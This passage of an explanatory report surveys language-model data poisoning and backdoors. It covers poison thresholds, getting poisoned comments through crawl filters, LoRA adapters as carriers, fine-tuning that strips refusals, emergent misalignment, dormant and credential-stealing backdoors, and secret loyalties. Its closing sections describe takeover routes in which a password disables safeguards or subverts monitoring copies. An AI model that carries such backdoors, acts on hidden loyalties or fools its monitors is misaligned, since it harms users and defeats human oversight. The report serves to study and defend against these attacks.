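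As $\beta$ grows, the exponent on $n$ shrinks towards zero and dataset size stops mattering. On this curve, an attack success rate of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 (3%) and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000 (0.034%). Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same points, so the curve summarises their data but is a poor guide to much larger datasets.

The results were similar for GPT-3.5-turbo, which the researchers could train only through OpenAI's fine-tuning API. A language-switching backdoor needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, mattered more than the amount of clean data. Raising it sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20. An attacker who only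 supplies data can't choose the learning rate, so they can't know in advance exactly how many examples they need.

Tan, Huang and Li (2025) found a similar threshold in *The 'Sure' Trap*. They planted a backdoor using poisoned examples whose only answer was the word "Sure". The backdoor's success rate levelled off after about 50 of these examples, in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and in models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Although the training data contained no harmful answers, the Llama models often continued past "Sure" and complied with harmful requests that contained the trigger, while GPT-3.5 usually stopped after "Sure".

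### When the proportion matters

Work published in 2026 supports the idea of a minimum count, but it also shows that clean data affects what the poison does.

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained an AI agent to send the user's credentials to an attacker once the system date reached a chosen year, while still doing the work the user had asked for. They ran 161 fine-tuning experiments on a 4-billion-parameter model, varying the number of poisoned and clean examples separately, and counted a backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time. No backdoor was installed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half the dataset. Installation became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples.

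Backdoors stayed hidden more often when poisoned examples made up a smaller share of the data. Ordinary requests triggered the backdoor no more than 2% of the time in 31 of 36 successfully backdoored models when poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, but in only 7 of 27 when they did. This is a weaker test of whether clean data dilutes the poison than Souly and colleagues' experiments, because the number of clean examples ranged only from 795 to 3,181.

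Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that clean data can strengthen an attack. They instructed a copy of Qwen3-8B, an open model, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German, but a model can pick up the habits of another copy of itself by training on its output, an effect called subliminal learning. Training a second copy on 5,000 of these lists alone produced no German answers. When the team added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, the trained model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English. Training for just as long on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect.

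Clarke and colleagues think that the clean lists resolve an ambiguity. In the poisoned data, the name Michael and the number task always occur together, so training has no way to tell which of them should go with German, and it tends to attach the habit to the task. Clean lists show the same task without the habit, which leaves the name as the better predictor. They express this in a simple statistical model:

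$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

$L$ is the strength of the habit when the trigger appears, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. $q$ measures how closely the clean data matches the poisoned task, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task without the trigger. The constants $a$ and $c$ describe how readily training attaches the habit to the task or to the trigger. If $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, which are illustrative values, 5,000 poisoned examples give an $L$ of 0.03 with no clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matched clean examples.

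Adding clean data doesn't shrink the term $c/n_p$, so the formula still implies a minimum number of poisoned examples. In the experiment, that minimum was about 500 poisoned lists among 100,000 clean ones. The effect weakened again when the share of poisoned data was so low that the average batch contained less than one poisoned example.

This happens only when the clean data resembles the poison. When Clarke and colleagues replaced the clean lists with general instructions, the German answers disappeared. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning datasets also included similar clean data, with one refusal of an untriggered harmful request for every poisoned example. Their results therefore don't show what would happen if an attacker supplied only the poisoned examples and the rest of the dataset contained nothing like them.

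In other settings, clean data does protect the model. Clarke and colleagues cite work on preference data in which attackers who poisoned less than about 5% of the comparisons failed to create a general-purpose backdoor.

Percentages are also the better measure for an attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the pretraining data and measured $\Delta$, the relative rise in perplexity on clean text. The damage roughly followed a power law:

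$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

Here $C$ and $a$ are fitted constants, unrelated to those in the previous formula. If $a$ were 2, halving the poisoned share would cut the damage to a quarter. Halder and colleagues proved that training with smoothly varying losses would generally give exactly 2, but their experiments gave non-integer exponents that changed with model size and training time. No single exponent predicts the damage to an untested model. Dilution does help here, because ordinary text exercises the same abilities the attacker is trying to degrade, whereas it rarely contains a backdoor's trigger.

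### Getting through collection and filtering

Souly and colleagues put their documents straight into the training data. An outsider who posts text on the web needs a crawler to collect it and the developer's filters to let it through. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how likely this is for text posted in public comment sections.

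They searched for comments in 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on. To avoid harming real sites, they replaced existing comments in their own copies of the pages with short questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. They then processed the pages with the tools used to build Dolma 3, an open pretraining dataset.

| Stage | Share that passes |
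|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| The planted comment survives conversion of the page to plain text | 71.9% |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition, blocked addresses and similar features | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% |

Multiplying the five figures gives about 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to place 250 poisoned documents. About 6,500 of those pages would have comments. Graf and colleagues estimate a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages, which they consider feasible with automated posting. Advertisements did not work, because the version of the page that Common Crawl saves does not include their text.

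The estimate may be too favourable to the attacker, because it ignores site defences against automated posting and relies on one developer's filters. A short comment also contains perhaps 50 tokens, while each of Souly and colleagues' documents contains 1,680, so the two aren't equivalent. When Graf and colleagues trained models on such short text, the smallest amount they gave their largest model was 0.001% of its data, or about 520,000 tokens. That is about 10,000 comments, and at a success rate of 0.13% an attacker would have to try nearly 8 million pages to place them.

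The type of poison also matters, because some developers have a model rewrite web text before they train on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the gibberish used in denial-of-service attacks but preserved about two thirds of the false or slanted claims. Poisoning through comments is therefore better suited to spreading propaganda than to planting the denial-of-service backdoor for which 250 documents were enough.

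*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), found that real propaganda pages from the Pravda network had already entered the Common Crawl web archive, and reported further signs that language models had ingested them. Presence in the archive alone doesn't show that the pages passed any developer's filters or changed a model's answers.

### How long a planted behaviour lasts

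Poison in pretraining data also has to survive everything the developer does to the model afterwards. Experiments disagree about how often it does.

Further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened Souly and colleagues' language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. Fine-tuning could remove it much faster. As a stand-in for safety training, the team trained poisoned models to answer German questions in English. Between 50 and 100 such examples greatly weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, and a similar exercise brought the backdoor's success rate in an open model with 6.9 billion parameters close to zero. This test favoured the defender, because the examples directly opposed the planted behaviour, and a developer who didn't know about the German answers would have no reason to write such examples.

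Earlier pretraining experiments gave mixed results on whether backdoors survive later training. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeated some of these experiments, notes that a denial-of-service backdoor survived when only 0.001% of the pretraining data was poisoned. But Souly and colleagues report that in the same work, backdoors that made a model comply with harmful requests mostly did not survive.

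Graf and colleagues tried to use poisoned data to make models favour one company over a competitor, with no trigger. The effect faded after ordinary fine-tuning, and faded more in larger models. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, poisoning 0.1% of the tokens raised the preference for the attacker's choice from 52.5% to 71.5%. After ordinary fine-tuning, the preference was 54.0% in the poisoned model and 51.3% in a clean one. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect, while the two largest kept less than 15%.

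*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* found the opposite trend. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token dataset so that an agent would run an attacker's command when it encountered a trigger. They then put each model through clean supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. In the 4-billion-parameter model, an attack using a trigger that could occur naturally in a user's request succeeded on 92.0% of prompts after supervised fine-tuning and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The success rate after reinforcement learning was 51.9% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 13.1% in the 0.6-billion-parameter model.

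These rates count a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command. A single attempt with the largest model succeeded 50.9% of the time, which is still high after three stages of clean training. With a rare string as the trigger, the 32-attempt rate was 10.5%.

The difference between the two studies may come from the trigger. Clean fine-tuning changes how a model answers ordinary questions, and a general preference shows up in those answers. A backdoor depends on a trigger that the clean examples probably never contain, so training on them is unlikely to change it much. But the studies also used different behaviours, model sizes and fine-tuning data, so neither trend will necessarily hold for much larger models.

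### More complex behaviour, larger models and filters

Producing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could choose, and 250 poisoned documents have not been enough for a harder one. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tested that number in five runs across all three model sizes, and the finished agents never ran the attacker's command.

The comparison is not quite fair, because their documents averaged only about 200 tokens. But 2,500 of them, roughly as much text as Souly and colleagues' 250, did little better. Even with 32 attempts per prompt, the success rate was 1.4% in the largest model and at most 0.1% in the others. In all five runs with 250 documents, the success rate was already zero after supervised fine-tuning, before preference tuning and reinforcement learning. Either the backdoor never formed or supervised fine-tuning erased it.

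Larger doses gave erratic results. With 50,000 documents and a rare trigger, the attack succeeded on 20.8% of prompts in the 1.7-billion-parameter model but 0.8% in the 4-billion one, which had trained on more text. This could mean that the proportion of poisoned data matters for complex behaviour. The difference could also be chance, because each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs of the same attack at a higher dose varied from 0.3% to 9.4% in the 1.7-billion model.

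Fine-tuning experiments also suggest that more complex backdoors require more poisoned examples. Pallakonda and colleagues needed at least 750 for their credential-stealing agent, compared with a few dozen for switching language or dropping a refusal. Different models, training settings and definitions of success could account for some of that gap.

There is little evidence from larger models. *Gaperon* (2025), a family of openly documented French-English models, includes harmless language-switching backdoors that its developers planted during pretraining. In the largest version, with 24 billion parameters, the triggers worked about 99% of the time. But the developers used 25,600 poisoned samples for each trigger, about 100 times the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed, so the result doesn't show whether 250 would have been enough.

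*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly treats the 13-billion-parameter result as evidence that an attack on a frontier model is plausible, but not as proof that a few hundred documents could plant a complex backdoor. For a model trained on 11 trillion tokens, 250 documents would be about 0.000004% of the data, roughly one-fortieth of the smallest share that succeeded in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

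Filtering raises the number of poisoned documents an attacker has to place, but doesn't change how many the model has to learn from. If a new filter removed nine tenths of the poison that now gets through, the attacker would have to place ten times as many documents. That could make a crude attack impractical, or at least easier to notice. The filter would do less against poison that doesn't look like the behaviour it teaches. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz et al. (2026) taught language models a secret response by poisoning less than 0.005% of their pretraining tokens. The secret never appeared in the training data, so a filter that searched for it would have found nothing to remove.

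## What can go wrong when an outside party fine-tunes a model?

When someone other than the developer fine-tunes a model, a person involved may plant a backdoor, or ordinary training may unintentionally weaken the model's safeguards. Neither takes much data. OpenAI's guide to its own service, *Supervised fine-tuning*, sets a minimum of 10 training examples and recommends starting with 50. Souly and colleagues needed about that many poisoned examples, a few dozen, to plant a simple backdoor.

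### Four arrangements

People use the phrase "third-party fine-tuning" for several business arrangements, and the attacker in one can be the victim in another.

| Arrangement | Possible attacker | Victim | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer tunes a provider's hosted model on the customer's own data | The customer | The provider, and anyone the tuned model harms | The examples and a few training settings |
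| A firm tunes a model on data bought from others | The seller, or someone who altered the data before delivery | The firm and its users | Some or all of the examples, but not the training |
| A firm hires someone to do the tuning | The hired tuner | The client and its users | The data, the training and the finished weights |
| A firm downloads weights or an adapter that a stranger tuned | The stranger | The firm and its users | Everything in the download, but not what the firm does with it next |

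A customer who fine-tunes a hosted model usually wants to use the result, so a malicious customer has little need for a hidden trigger. They more likely want a model that no longer refuses harmful requests. The fine-tuned copy normally belongs to that customer's account, and the provider's other customers keep using the original.

A firm that buys data runs the training itself and can read every example first. It is in the same position as the honest developer in the poisoning formula, and the seller is one of several people who could have altered the data before the firm received it.

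According to the survey *Unique Security and Privacy Threats of Large Language Models* (2024), an outside party who customises a model can see the client's data and manipulate the entire training process. A dishonest party can therefore choose how many poisoned examples to add and check that the backdoor works before handing the model over. The client may receive only the finished model, and ordinary test questions are unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

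Downloading a stranger's model carries similar risks, except that the stranger doesn't know who the victim will be. Grosse and colleagues found in a survey that the practice is common.

A single project can combine several of these arrangements. For example, a hospital might hire a consultant who downloads a stranger's model and fine-tunes it on purchased data. If the finished model misbehaves, the consultant, the model's creator or the data seller could be responsible, and the hospital might not be able to tell which.

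In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) sort attacks by whether the attacker can reach the training data, the weights, a shared adapter or a hosted tuning service, and find that most papers study attackers who can reach the data. They also ran representative attacks under the same conditions. The results varied greatly from model to model, so a success rate measured on one model is weak evidence about another. Attacks that edit weights directly had worked on older models but no longer worked on recent open ones. Backdoors reported to carry over between languages almost perfectly in larger models failed completely in models of 1 to 4 billion parameters.

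### How a small adapter can carry a backdoor

Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so tuning a model with 8 billion parameters produces another file of 8 billion numbers. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which takes less compute, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them.

Most of a language model's weights sit in matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. Each layer of the model multiplies its input by such matrices. LoRA replaces a matrix $W$ with

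$$W' = W + BA$$

where $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ has $d$ rows and only $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. (Implementations usually also multiply $BA$ by a fixed scaling factor.) The number $r$, called the rank, is small, often 8 or 16. Because $B$ is tall and thin and $A$ is short and wide, their product has the same shape as $W$ but takes far fewer numbers to store. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, $B$ and $A$ together contain

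$$8 \times (4{,}096 + 4{,}096) = 65{,}536$$

numbers, or 0.4% as many. Training usually starts with $B$ full of zeros, so the model behaves exactly like the original at first and departs from it as training changes $A$ and $B$. The adapter file holds these pairs of thin matrices, one pair for each matrix that the tuner chose to adapt.

Writing out what a layer does to an input $x$ shows why so small a file can hold a backdoor:

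$$W'x = Wx + B(Ax)$$

The first term is what the original model would have computed. In the second term, $A$ reduces the input to $r$ numbers, and $B$ turns those numbers into a correction. If the rank is 1, $A$ produces a single number that measures how strongly some feature is present in the input, and $B$ adds a fixed pattern in proportion to that number. For the teapot backdoor, training would adjust $A$ so that the number is close to zero in ordinary text and large after the words "silver teapot", and adjust $B$ so that the pattern pushes the model towards Spanish. The adapter does not have to contain any Spanish, because the base model can already write it. A real adapter spreads this work over many layers, but it still only needs to detect a condition and steer the model towards something the model can already do.

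Someone who runs LoRA on a mixture of clean and poisoned examples minimises the ordinary training loss, as in full fine-tuning, but adjusts only the adapter's matrices $A$ and $B$.

A firm can therefore download a genuine base model from its developer, confirm that the file is intact, and still end up with a backdoored system by loading a stranger's adapter. A digital signature on the adapter would prove only who published it. If the firm keeps the two files separate, it can remove the adapter and get the clean model back. But many users merge them by computing $W'$ once and saving the result. They then need a copy of the original model to recover it. Li and colleagues note that people now commonly share both adapters and merged weights.

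Hosted services use adapters too. Google Cloud lets customers set the adapter's size when they fine-tune Gemini models. *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* explains that a larger adapter can learn more complex tasks but needs more data and time.

### Losing refusals by accident

The best-known side effect of fine-tuning is that a model stops refusing harmful requests. Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centred AI, summarised the early evidence in a policy brief. Researchers from Stanford, Princeton, Virginia Tech and IBM fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public API. Ten harmful examples, costing less than $0.20, made the model comply with a wide range of harmful requests, including kinds that the examples did not cover. Sets of 10 to 100 examples with no explicitly harmful content also worked. The researchers concluded that the training had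 removed the model's guardrails and exposed behaviour it had already learned.

Those attacks were deliberate, but the paper behind Stanford HAI's brief reported that fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards when users don't intend it to, and later measurements support this. In *Watch your steps* (2025), Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues trained two of Meta's small Llama 3.2 models on four popular datasets with no harmful purpose. Each run had 2,000 steps of 32 examples. The table gives the share of harmful requests that got past the models' safeguards before and after this training.

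| Training data | 1-billion-parameter model | 3-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None (before tuning) | 13.9% | 4.4% |
| General instructions | 10.6% | 11.0% |
| Programming | 32.6% | 42.7% |
| Mathematics | 19.8% | 24.2% |
| Medical questions | 8.8% | 22.5% |

The 3-billion-parameter model became less safe after fine-tuning on each of the four datasets, and after the programming data it complied with harmful requests almost ten times as often. The smaller model became slightly safer on two of the four. These runs were only the comparison group for a different experiment, so they don't explain the pattern. One plausible reason is that such datasets contain few refusals, so training rewards the model for answering whatever it is asked and does nothing to maintain its tendency to refuse.

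In 2026, Li and colleagues tested newer instruction-tuned models than those in which researchers first noticed the problem, and again found that fine-tuning on purely harmless examples could undermine safety training. They prefer the word "drift" to "weakening" because fine-tuning can also make a model refuse reasonable requests.

A firm that tunes a model for its own use both causes this kind of failure and is harmed by it. The developer's published safety results apply to the model before tuning, and the table suggests that the firm can't use the subject of the tuning data to predict how much of that safety will remain.

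### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

A model that loses its refusals complies with harmful requests. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found a stranger effect, which they called emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that they fine-tuned several models on conversations in which the assistant supplied code with security vulnerabilities. The tuned models wrote insecure code, as expected, but also gave toxic and otherwise troubling answers to general questions unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model specialised in code.

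Two comparison datasets help narrow down the cause. Training on secure code did not produce the effect, so fine-tuning on code is not enough by itself. Training on insecure code did not produce it either when the user in the examples wanted the code for a legitimate educational purpose. The difference seems to be what the examples imply about the assistant. Giving flawed code to someone who hasn't asked for it is a kind of betrayal, and training on such examples may make the model more like an assistant that would betray its users in other ways.

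*Re-Emergent Misalignment* builds directly on this work and attributes the change to erosion of the model's earlier safety training. Stanford's brief gives a similar explanation, in which fine-tuning strips away guardrails and exposes what was underneath. The simplest version of this idea is hard to reconcile with the educational dataset, because if any training on vulnerable code eroded the safeguards, the code's stated purpose should not matter. Erosion could still be part of the explanation if some examples conflict with the safety training much more than others.

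For a firm that buys training data, the finding means that faulty data on one narrow subject can affect how the model behaves on every subject. A vendor could cause this unintentionally by selling carelessly written code. Unlike a backdoor, the damage needs no trigger and can appear in ordinary conversation, so it is easier to notice if the firm tests its coding model on subjects other than code.

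### Backdoors that survive fine-tuning

When a firm downloads a stranger's model and trains it further on its own clean data, the training sometimes removes harmful behaviour. Souly and colleagues, for example, removed a backdoor they had planted by training directly against it.

Training on an unrelated task is less reliable at removing a backdoor. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a model that revealed its operator's system prompt whenever the input's length met a certain condition. After the researchers tuned this model to sort news articles by topic, the attack still succeeded about 40% of the time. The tuned model sorted 91.55% of articles correctly, against 91.68% for one tuned from a clean base, so a firm that checked only accuracy would have had no reason to suspect it.

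An attacker can also design a backdoor to survive further training. But *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), which concerns image models, notes that the methods for doing this often leave the published model visibly compromised, so a careful downloader could catch it before training begins. Some attackers could avoid that problem by publishing a model whose harmful behaviour is not yet active.

### Backdoors that stay dormant until the user adapts the model

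*BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a dormant backdoor in image classifiers. The victim adapts a classifier to a new task by a method related to fine-tuning that leaves the model's weights fixed. Instead, the victim trains a visual prompt, which is a border of pixels added to every picture. The backdoor responds only when a picture has both the victim's border and the attacker's trigger.

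In a test with ten categories of everyday pictures, the backdoored model classified 98.66% of triggered pictures as "automobile" once the victim had learned a prompt, compared with 12.44% for a clean model. Without a learned prompt, the figure for triggered pictures was 0.10%, the same as for a clean model. This is about what chance would give, because that test used the model's original task, which has 1,000 categories. Six existing defences were largely ineffective against the attack.

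The attacker did not need the victim's data. When Yang and colleagues prepared the backdoor with a different collection of similar photographs, it still worked on 97.64% of pictures containing the trigger. When they used pictures of faces instead, it worked on 79.26%, but the model got only 11.50% of ordinary pictures right, so a victim would have been unlikely to use it.

For language models, the closest equivalent is the main experiment in *Watch your steps*. Gloaguen and colleagues produced models that behaved normally until a user fine-tuned them on a dataset the user chose. The fine-tuning itself triggers the bad behaviour, whereas a word or phrase in the input triggers the backdoors described so far. Afterwards, the model misbehaves for everyone who uses it.

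In one version, the hidden behaviour was to insert an advertising phrase into answers. Before fine-tuning, the two affected models did this in 0.3% of their answers. The rates rose to 27.5% and 65.3% after fine-tuning on mathematics problems, and to 48.3% and 43.8% after fine-tuning on medical questions. But they were only 0.1% and 0.6% after fine-tuning on one set of general instructions, so the attacker could not rely on every user's fine-tuning to activate the behaviour.

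A second version removed the model's safeguards. Before tuning, the altered 3-billion-parameter Llama model let through 3.1% of harmful requests, compared with 4.4% for the genuine model. After tuning, it let through between 55.5% and 94.7%, depending on the dataset, compared with at most 42.7% for the genuine model. When tuned on mathematics, the altered 1-billion-parameter model let through 93.0%, compared with 19.8% for the genuine one. A firm that had tuned the altered model might well have blamed ordinary fine-tuning, which also weakens safeguards.

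These results come from small models, and hiding the behaviour made them perform worse. The altered 3-billion-parameter model scored 56.4% on a test of school mathematics, compared with 68.5% for the genuine release, and the advertising models also scored lower on most tests. Somebody who compared an altered copy with the original might notice the difference, but that comparison isn't possible for a model with no well-known original.

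Fine-tuning can also activate a planted behaviour by accident. *All-in-One* (2026) describes an attack designed to be triggered by other changes that users make to downloaded models. The researchers fine-tuned the compromised model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, on two harmless datasets. With Wikipedia text, one planted behaviour appeared 71% of the time and another 93% of the time within 100 training steps, and both rates were still high after 1,500 steps. With programming examples, the first behaviour was absent at step 100, and the second peaked at 14% before falling to zero. The researchers don't yet know which features of a dataset explain the difference.

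*Poison-then-Hide* extends dormant backdoors to image models whose users retrain all of the weights. Some earlier attacks assumed that part of the model would stay frozen. Because several such attacks have now been demonstrated, a safety test of a downloaded model applies only to the version tested. A firm that tests or scans a model on arrival should do so again after each round of training. The first test is still worth doing because it can catch cruder attacks.

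### Stealing the data used for tuning

A malicious publisher may care more about the firm's fine-tuning data than about how the tuned model behaves. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) showed that the publisher of an open model can later extract some of the data that a user fine-tunes it on. The extracted text matched the real data more closely as the number of training passes over the dataset rose from one to ten.

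*Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines the theft of short secrets scattered through a company's files, such as passwords for software services and personal identification numbers. In its scenario, a firm downloads a model along with the publisher's code, trains it on a machine with no internet connection, and then offers the result as an online service. The publisher, who could only query that service like any other user, recovered more than 98% of the targeted secrets character for character. The main tests used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, whose performance on its intended task did not suffer.

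This attack resembles malware in that it depends on code that comes with the model, but the stolen information leaves inside the trained weights, which the firm itself puts online. Keeping the training machine offline therefore doesn't prevent the theft. Nearly half of the 60 most-liked large text-generation models on Hugging Face required users to run code supplied by the publisher, so the opportunity for this attack is widespread. A firm can reduce the risk by removing passwords and personal details from its data before training, so that the model can't memorise them.

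### How providers screen fine-tuning jobs

A provider that hosts the training can inspect the data, the finished model and the model's answers in use, while a firm that trains a model on its own computers has only its own checks. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) lists these three inspections among current defences, along with changes to the training, such as mixing in examples of safe behaviour.

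Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes two of these checks for customers tuning GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Before training, an automatic system checks the uploaded data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds such content above a set level of severity, the job fails and the customer receives a list of the categories it found. After training, the system runs simulated conversations with the tuned model and checks the answers for the same kinds of content. A model that produces too much of it cannot be deployed. Customers cannot change the thresholds, even if they have looser or stricter content filters for other uses. Microsoft stores only the verdict, deployable or not deployable, and does not charge for failed jobs.

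OpenAI tests each tuned model in 13 categories, which include advice on illegal acts, propaganda, sensitive data, threats and instructions for self-harm. Each category has its own threshold for failed answers. If a model exceeds one, OpenAI blocks its deployment and tells the customer which category was responsible. OpenAI also advises customers to run their own tests, since its categories may not cover what matters in a particular application.

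Screening has rejected work that customers consider harmless. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user complained that the company had rejected clean data as an "unsafe training file" without explaining why. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another user had trained GPT-4.1 mini to turn questions about data into plans for analysing it. The model passed OpenAI's tests once, then failed them after training on the same dataset with the same settings. Someone replied that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this from happening again. Two complaints can't establish how often such errors occur, but the second shows that a verdict can depend on the state of the screening system as well as on the data.

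Missing harmful fine-tuning matters more for security than flagging harmless fine-tuning, and *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* warns that harmful fine-tuning can pass the existing checks. The checks are also aimed mainly at customers who want a harmful model. If a customer has unknowingly bought poisoned data, passing the provider's checks does not establish that the data is trustworthy.

### What providers offered and restricted in 2026

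OpenAI will stop accepting new fine-tuning jobs on January 6, 2027, but it began turning customers away well before then. In May it closed the service to organisations that had never used it, and from July 2 it also excluded those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. Tuned versions of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, two of the last models that customers could tune with their own examples, will stop working on January 14.

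Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its own cloud service, kept some of them available for longer. In *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on its blog, the company promised existing customers they could keep training those two models until at least the end of September 2026 and use the results until March 31, 2027. Customers can use tuned GPT-4.1 models for a year after training ends. In May, Microsoft (2026) also announced that it would offer reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5, a newer and more capable model, but with gated access.

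Amazon's Bedrock service offered models from Amazon and other companies. In July 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed several of Amazon's Nova models and seven Llama models. The only Anthropic model on the list was Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024. In February 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs* announced that customers could use reinforcement fine-tuning on open models, including Qwen and OpenAI's GPT-OSS.

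Google went furthest in letting customers fine-tune its own recent models. In June 2026, Google Cloud's instructions for supervised fine-tuning included a worked example with Gemini 3.5 Flash and recommended at least 100 to 500 training examples.

Customers could therefore still fine-tune hosted models in 2026, but mostly not the strongest ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, and OpenAI was about to close its own fine-tuning service to everyone. Some of OpenAI's customers will probably manage with better prompts, since newer models follow instructions more reliably. Others may move to open-weight models. They would then lose the provider's screening of their training and have to judge for themselves whether the model, the data and any adapters they download are safe.

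## How does a hidden loyalty differ from a backdoor with a fixed response?

Most of the backdoors described so far give one response that the attacker chose in advance, such as gibberish, a change of language or a particular command. An attacker who plants a secret loyalty instead gives the model the goal of advancing a principal's interests, and the model works out how to do so. Suppose the words "silver teapot" activated a loyalty to a chemical company. The model might play down a pollution report in one conversation and leak a rival's formula in another, even though the attacker had foreseen neither request.

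A tester therefore can't look for one telltale answer. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, define a narrow loyalty as a shift in probability. If $A$ is the principal and $c$ is the condition that activates the loyalty, their definition amounts to

$$P_{\text{trained}}(\text{favours } A \mid c) > P_{\text{original}}(\text{favours } A \mid c)$$

while the two probabilities stay about equal whenever $c$ is absent. An honest model will sometimes defend a chemical company too, so a single favourable answer proves little. The tester has to compare many answers with those of a similar model that has no loyalty.

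### Three catastrophic outcomes

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a research note by Tom Davidson, describes three kinds of planted behaviour that could lead to someone using AI to seize power. The attacker could be a foreign state, a company employee, a misaligned AI system or a combination of these.

| Planted behaviour | When it is active | Route to catastrophe |
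|---|---|---|
| Always-active loyalty | All the time | The model carries out the company's AI research and gives its successors the same loyalty, until all the company's most capable systems share it |
| Password-activated loyalty | After the model reads the password | An insider puts the password into the company's code or a system prompt, copies of the model pass it on to each other, and together they make later models loyal |
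| Password that removes all safeguards | For the instructions that follow the password | An insider uses the unrestricted model to plant a loyalty in later models |

Davidson finds the safeguard-removing password much less worrying than either loyalty, but thinks it may be much harder to defend against. The model needs no goal of its own, because it obeys whoever supplies the password. A model with such a password is worse than an ordinary unrestricted model because companies use copies of a model to monitor other copies. An attacker who got the password into text that a monitor reads could take over the monitor and stop it from reporting the attack.

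All three routes involve AI systems shaping their successors. Davidson believes the attacks become potentially catastrophic once AI matches human experts at AI research, and his two loyalty scenarios assume that AI has taken over nearly all of that work. Until then, people make most of the decisions about the next model, so a loyal model has fewer chances to pass its loyalty on. A model compromised today probably won't still be in use when the stakes are highest.

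By late 2026, AI was doing a large part of this research under human direction. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%.

METR found that benchmark scores at Anthropic had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). Human researchers were still in control, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who summarised METR as concluding that AI could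 not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Outsiders can check only part of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

On these accounts, AI had not reached Davidson's threshold, but its success rate on longer tasks had more than doubled in seven months. AI may also gain access to the training pipeline before it has expert ability. When the OpenAI agents changed evaluation settings in July 2026, people still directed most of the company's research.

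### When the model acts, and who chooses the action

Kwon and colleagues (2026) classify loyalties along two axes in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises both axes. Activation breadth runs from a narrow, attacker-defined trigger to a model that continuously judges whether the moment is right. Action space breadth runs from a single preset action to actions that the model selects to suit the situation. The table gives an example of each combination of extremes.

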